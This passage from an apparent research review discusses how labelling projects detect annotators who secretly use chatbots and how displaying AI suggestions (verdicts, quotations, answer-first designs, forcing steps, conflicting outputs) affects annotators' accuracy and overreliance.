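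Tab changes are weaker evidence. Flagging everyone who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open questions matched the main signals for 80% of participants, but treating everyone as honest would have matched them for 77%. False alarms could be more common in labelling, because conscientious annotators may keep the codebook open in another tab.

Speed is also a doubtful sign of AI use, although 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers relied on it, as do the reviewers in Cox's report. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for other participants, though the difference was not statistically significant.

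When AI use is rare, honest people make up a larger share of those who fail a test for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* cites a 2026 preprint by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues in which about 2% of verified humans failed tests meant to detect AI, compared with 6% of participants on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If the tests catch every AI and wrongly flag 2% of honest people on both platforms, about a third of those who failed on Prolific were honest, compared with 3% on Mechanical Turk. Withholding pay from everyone who failed would therefore be unfair to many Prolific workers.

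Workers may also have little chance to defend themselves. According to Cox, an internal document tells reviewers on OpenAI projects not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". It also tells them not to explain their suspicions, since that would help people hide their AI use. Withholding the reasons is understandable, but it leaves an innocent contractor with no specific evidence to dispute.

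Monitoring annotators also raises privacy concerns. Xu and Malkin recorded internet addresses, typing, clicks, mouse movements and copied or pasted text, and told participants about the recording in the consent form. Pasted text can include private information unrelated to the task. Xu and Malkin mention screen recording as a last resort, which would provide much better evidence but be far more intrusive. For a labelling project, it seems reasonable to record only what the team will use, and to treat an odd pattern as a reason to read someone's work or ask them about it.

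### Open questions and requests

Answers to open questions can be inspected for signs of AI use. Xu and Malkin asked, "What's the shape of a red ball?", and 80% of suspected AI users called it a sphere or spherical, while 69% of other participants said "round" or "a circle". Many people know the word "sphere", so using it is weak evidence about any individual. Another question asked whom participants would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Checking for that answer rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses about two thirds of the suspected users. Both patterns reflect the chatbots of 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

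A labelling project could instead ask annotators to explain a few of their labels in a sentence. A good explanation would show that either the annotator or a chatbot had considered the message, but the project would still have to work out which. Having to write explanations would also give annotators who were tempted to use a chatbot one more reason to do so.

Asking people not to use AI takes little effort, and the evidence that it works is encouraging but thin. Xu and Malkin's survey told participants that the researchers needed real people's opinions and asked them to agree to work without AI. Suspected use on Prolific fell from four people out of 50 to none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Velutharambath and colleagues caution that a warning might also give people the idea of using AI.

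Requests to answer without AI may work better on software that fills in surveys by itself. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial AI agents to complete their survey. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude refused in all 30 attempts and Perplexity finished 7 of 30. Gemini refused with or without the request. Such a request is useful as a first barrier, although other agents or instructions might produce different results.

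Disabling paste was less successful. It can keep people from using a chatbot, but it doesn't make them want to do the task. On Mechanical Turk, 29% of the answers given with paste disabled were useless, such as "yes" to an open question.

If a task is mostly factual, a project may do better to allow AI and ask annotators to say when they used it and for what. Of the 120 researchers who gave Velutharambath and colleagues an opinion on this, about half thought AI help could be acceptable in some circumstances. Disclosure gives the project a partial record of how AI was used, provided that annotators don't lose pay for admitting it. It doesn't help when the project wants the annotator's own reading, such as whether a message sounds sarcastic.

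### Looking for copying in the labels themselves

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that needs only the labels. The project has a model label the items, then asks whether annotators agree with each other in ways that the model's labels can't explain. For each annotator, the score is roughly:

score = agreement with a colleague on the same item − agreement with the colleague's label for a random item that the model labelled the same way

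Suppose the model labels ten messages "praise", and a colleague thinks three of them are complaints. An annotator who copies the model matches the colleague on 70% of the messages, and also matches the colleague's label for a randomly chosen message 70% of the time. The score is the difference between these two rates, so this annotator scores zero. An annotator who spots the same three complaints as the colleague matches on every message but matches the label for a randomly chosen message 58% of the time, and so scores 0.42. Ordinary agreement statistics can't show this difference.

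Zhang and colleagues tested the method on labels for offensive social media comments and on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. A randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset. Some real workers scored below the average cheater. They may have had difficult items or may have been cheating themselves, so a low score doesn't prove that a worker cheated.

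The method works best when the project correctly guesses which model people are using, and it needs many labels per person. Workers in the two datasets labelled an average of 73 and about 180 items, compared with about 20 in the New York experiment. The method should also become less sensitive as models improve, because a model that labels items as people do leaves little human agreement for the method to explain. When the task itself supplies the suggestions, the project doesn't need to guess the model and could use the same score to look for annotators who copy them.

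The simulated cheaters copied GPT-4's answer on every item, but real annotators may form their own view of a message first and adopt the chatbot's answer only when unsure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that detecting annotators who form their own answer before deciding to cheat may require checking many labels against known answers.

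## Which ways of showing suggestions preserve the annotator's own judgement?

A labelling project decides what appears next to the item, though it has little control over what annotators do in another browser tab. It can show a label, the reasons for it, or only the passages relevant to the question, either before or after the annotator answers. Researchers have tested several of these designs against ordinary suggestions or unassisted work. Other projects have adopted a design because it seemed sensible, without comparing it with anything.

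### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed test is a series of fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. Jain and colleagues asked Prolific crowdworkers whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences dated from late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers had already labelled them all. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence.

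The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individuals working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than a majority vote of unassisted people. Jain and colleagues proposed letting the AI label the other sentences by itself, and studied what help people should get with these 280.

They ran ten conditions with about 72 people in each, and nobody took part in more than one. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, and the last saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Jain and colleagues defined overreliance as excess error on the sentences the AI had got wrong. The main results were:

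| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Adding the AI's confidence to that display also led to overreliance, and so did showing the overall verdict and confidence without the reasoning. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than the unassisted group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

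These effects appeared even though the screen warned people in several places that the AI's output could be misleading. When Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus of an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still overrelied. In other experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying for accuracy did make people override AI advice more often. It also found that people rarely admitted uncertainty once they had advice. With no money at stake, they declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. If a labelling project offers a "can't tell" option, suggestions might therefore make annotators stop using it.

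Quotations with search results were the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. They raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. This is promising, but the researchers compared nine displays with the baseline, and even if all nine were useless, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one doing this well by luck. The results where the AI was wrong are also too imprecise to rule out a drop in accuracy of about five percentage points. The quotations may have been sound even when the AI's verdict was wrong, which would make them safer than evidence from a model that selects misleading passages.

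In the transit agency's task, the equivalent would be to highlight "forty minutes late" and show the codebook's rule about faults, but let the annotator choose the label. This is harder for a subjective question. If the agency asks whether the message sounds sarcastic, highlighting "lovely" already hints at an answer.

Leaving out the verdict also gives up some of the benefit of good suggestions. Where the AI was right, people were 86% accurate if they saw its verdict, but only 79.3% accurate if they saw quotations without it. At these rates, showing the verdict would produce more accurate labels overall if the AI were right on more than about 74% of the items people reviewed. This assumes that people would respond to a better AI in the same way. The experiments give some support for this, since other displays did better than quotations on sentences the AI was more confident about. Showing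 the verdict may therefore be best for a project that has a very good model and only wants accurate labels, but it doesn't suit one that wants independent readings.

The best display also changed as people gained experience. When Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who had practised in the meantime, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. More skilled people make fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, and it can mislead them on more answers they would have got right. A display that works in a pilot with new annotators could therefore lower their accuracy a few months later.

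### Asking for the annotator's answer first

A project can also leave the suggestion unchanged but show it only after the annotator has chosen a label. *WhoSaidIt* used this design to prevent anchoring. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the model and the annotator disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The reasoning is plausible, but the study did not measure how much anchoring the design prevented. It did not compare the design with showing the model's output first, and only one person labelled the material in each language.

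Better evidence on order comes from outside labelling. In *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products after reading an AI summary and user reviews. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came before the reviews than after them. The influence of the reviews did not depend on the order. An AI's answer may therefore have less effect on people who already have another basis for judgement, such as their own reading of the item.

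*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start with radiologists who had to record a provisional decision first. Recording a decision first did not lengthen the task, which surprised the researchers, but the radiologists who had to do so rated the AI's advice as less useful. In labelling, judging first means doing the whole task by hand, so it is unlikely to be faster than working without suggestions.

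Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion seems to lead people to keep their mistakes as well as their correct answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI disagreed with a person's initial judgement, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

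A project can get around this by saving both answers. The first answers are an independent set of labels for testing the model, and the revised ones may be more accurate.

Berger and colleagues propose going further and never showing people the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge each item separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If people are right with probability p, the AI is right with probability m, and their errors are unrelated, the accuracy of this method is

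m × (1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − m) × p²

The first term covers items the AI gets right, where at least one of the two people must also be right. The second covers items the AI gets wrong, where both people must be right. If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, overall accuracy is about 93%. But on the items the AI gets wrong, accuracy is only 64%, compared with 80% for one person working alone.

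Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the method by combining existing unassisted answers. The method was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. But where the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. It also needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

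Annotators never see the AI's suggestions under this method, so the AI can't influence their judgement, but its vote still counts towards the final label. If the agency used these labels to test the same AI, errors the AI shared with just one annotator would be counted as correct.

An option that takes less work is to have people label a small batch by hand before they see any of the model's labels. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) studied what happens without this step. Twenty people wrote instructions for a language model to label the sentiment of tweets, looked at the results and revised their instructions. After at least four rounds, only nine had brought the model's labels closer to the ones they assigned by hand at the end of the session, so reviewing the model's labels was evidently not a reliable way for people to get the labels they wanted. *Prompting in the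 Dark* recommends starting with a small hand-labelled set, but did not test whether this would have helped.

### Making people think before they accept

Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick decision to make people think. Buçinca and colleagues tested three, in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask to see it. The 199 crowdworkers in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient other than the one with the most carbohydrates.

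On the meals where the AI was wrong, people working without it chose the right ingredient to replace 49% of the time. This fell to 8% among people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and to 27% among people given a forcing step. The forcing steps therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. People given a forcing step still followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% without one.

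The forcing steps did not noticeably reduce the benefit of the AI. Across all meals, people with AI chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a step and 56% without one, both well above the 42% for people without AI. The three steps did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment doesn't show whether a project needs a full first answer or only a short delay.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, notes that people in this research often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. The ratings that Buçinca and colleagues collected suggest that the burden is fairly small on average. People rated the system as more complex with a forcing step (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task more difficult, and their trust and willingness to use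 the system were not significantly lower. However, the people who most wanted to use the system tended to do worse where the AI was wrong, so a project that chose its display by annotators' preferences could easily pick a bad one.

Forced steps worked less well when people had to edit text. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 employees of a large company each corrected eight AI-written answers to questions about matters such as leave and travel, to produce training data for a chatbot. Half of the answers had no basis in the company document supplied with the question. Depending on their group, people wrote their own answer first, read the document first, or saw highlights on the parts of the document most similar to the AI's answer. Each person had this help on half of the tasks.

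The finished answers averaged 5.8 out of 6 for quality when the AI's text was right and 4.3 when it was wrong. None of the three steps significantly reduced this gap, but with so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI's text was also wrong on the same four questions for everyone, so part of the gap may be due to those questions being harder.

Most people rejected the wrong text, but some copied it and then added the right answer. One person wrote that an employee could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel booking, then told them to use their own card. The same thing could happen in a labelling task that allows several labels per item. An annotator could keep all their own labels and tick the model's labels too. This would look like careful work if the project only checked whether the original labels were still there.

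Writing an answer first did not always stop people from adopting the AI's errors. One person first wrote that they did not have the requested information, then replaced this with a version of the AI's wrong answer. Some people also disliked the extra work, and one commented, "It's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". Ashktorab and colleagues suggest using such steps only when the AI is not very confident. That would save effort but miss any errors the AI makes confidently.

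### Showing two conflicting answers

An annotator who sees both "praise" and "complaint" as suggestions has to choose between them and can't simply accept the AI's answer. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) used this idea to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models from different companies read each entry. If they agreed on a field, such as a doctor's address, the system accepted it automatically. If they disagreed, a person saw both versions beside the original page and decided. A second pair of models and another person did the same, and a final reviewer settled the remaining differences.

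Yi argues that showing annotators two conflicting outputs reduces anchoring, but did not compare this with showing a single suggestion. On one test page, the whole process had a word error rate of 0.3%, compared with 4% to 14% for the individual models. The process can therefore produce accurate transcriptions, but the test did not measure how much the two-answer display contributed.

Showing two wrong options can make it seem as though one of them must be right, which may explain one of the two remaining errors. The reference transcription of a word was "Taibout", but the models in the second pair read "Taitbout" and "Taihout", and the person resolving the conflict chose "Taitbout". The print was hard to read, so someone without suggestions might have made the same mistake. The first pair had agreed on "Taitbout", so nobody questioned it there.

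Accepting every agreement also leaves most of the data without human review. Each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of the 13,595 fields in the full dataset. Yi had people check 60 of the agreed fields and they found no errors, but the error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The method relies on different models making different mistakes. That is more plausible for reading old print than for interpreting conversations, where Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than with people.

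The two opposing outputs in the Google DeepMind experiments come closest to a direct test. People who saw only one such output overrelied on the AI, but people who saw both did not. However, where the AI was right, those who saw both were no more accurate than the unassisted group. Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored the outputs, which together were twice as long as the next longest display. Two short labels would be easier to take in. Showing them only when two models really disagree, as Yi did, might also be more useful than having one model argue both sides of every question.

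### Do experts resist wrong suggestions better?

Schroeder and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers are particularly open to influence, but leave the question of whether experts anchor less to later work. A proper comparison would give both groups the same items and the same wrong suggestions, and also measure how well each group labels without suggestions. None of the studies here did this, so the evidence comes from experts and crowdworkers doing different tasks.

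The most relevant older study is Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. Eighteen clinicians marked medical terms in patients' notes and matched each term to one of more than 400,000 concepts. In the first part, some of them got a list of ten possible concepts after marking a term themselves. When the right concept was missing from the list, they searched for it more than 80% of the time. But they searched less often when the researchers had removed a right answer that the software would normally have found, and they correctly labelled only 53% of these terms, compared with 76% for clinicians in the other groups.

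In the second part, most of the clinicians saw notes in which software had already marked and labelled many terms. The typical clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels, which is fairly good, although individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%. Clinicians were worse at removing marks that should not have been there, and kept 33% on average. Flags showing whether the software was confident in a label made no noticeable difference.

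The clinicians with pre-marked notes also looked less carefully for terms the software had missed. They found 58% of these terms, while those who started from blank notes found 74%. Counting only the errors that clinicians accepted would not show this difference. The result suggests that annotators keep more of their own judgement when they choose what to label before seeing any labels, as in the first part, than when the page is filled in for them.

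In a newer study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts made estimates without AI advice and then, two weeks later, with it. In about 7% of cases, an accurate first estimate became inaccurate after wrong advice. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, since people do not give identical estimates two weeks apart. Time pressure did not make the changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The more experienced experts relied less on the AI.

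Experience may therefore help, but skill at the task is not enough to prevent overreliance. The clinician who accepted 58% of the wrong labels had been more accurate than average for their group in the first part of the study, and the one who accepted 8% had found fewer terms than average. In the Google DeepMind experiments, practice made people better at checking facts, yet the fullest display still lowered their accuracy.

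Experts may not notice the effect on their own work. In the exit survey, all the clinicians who had worked with pre-marked notes said the marks made it easier to find the remaining terms, but only one of them had found a larger share of those terms than in the first part.
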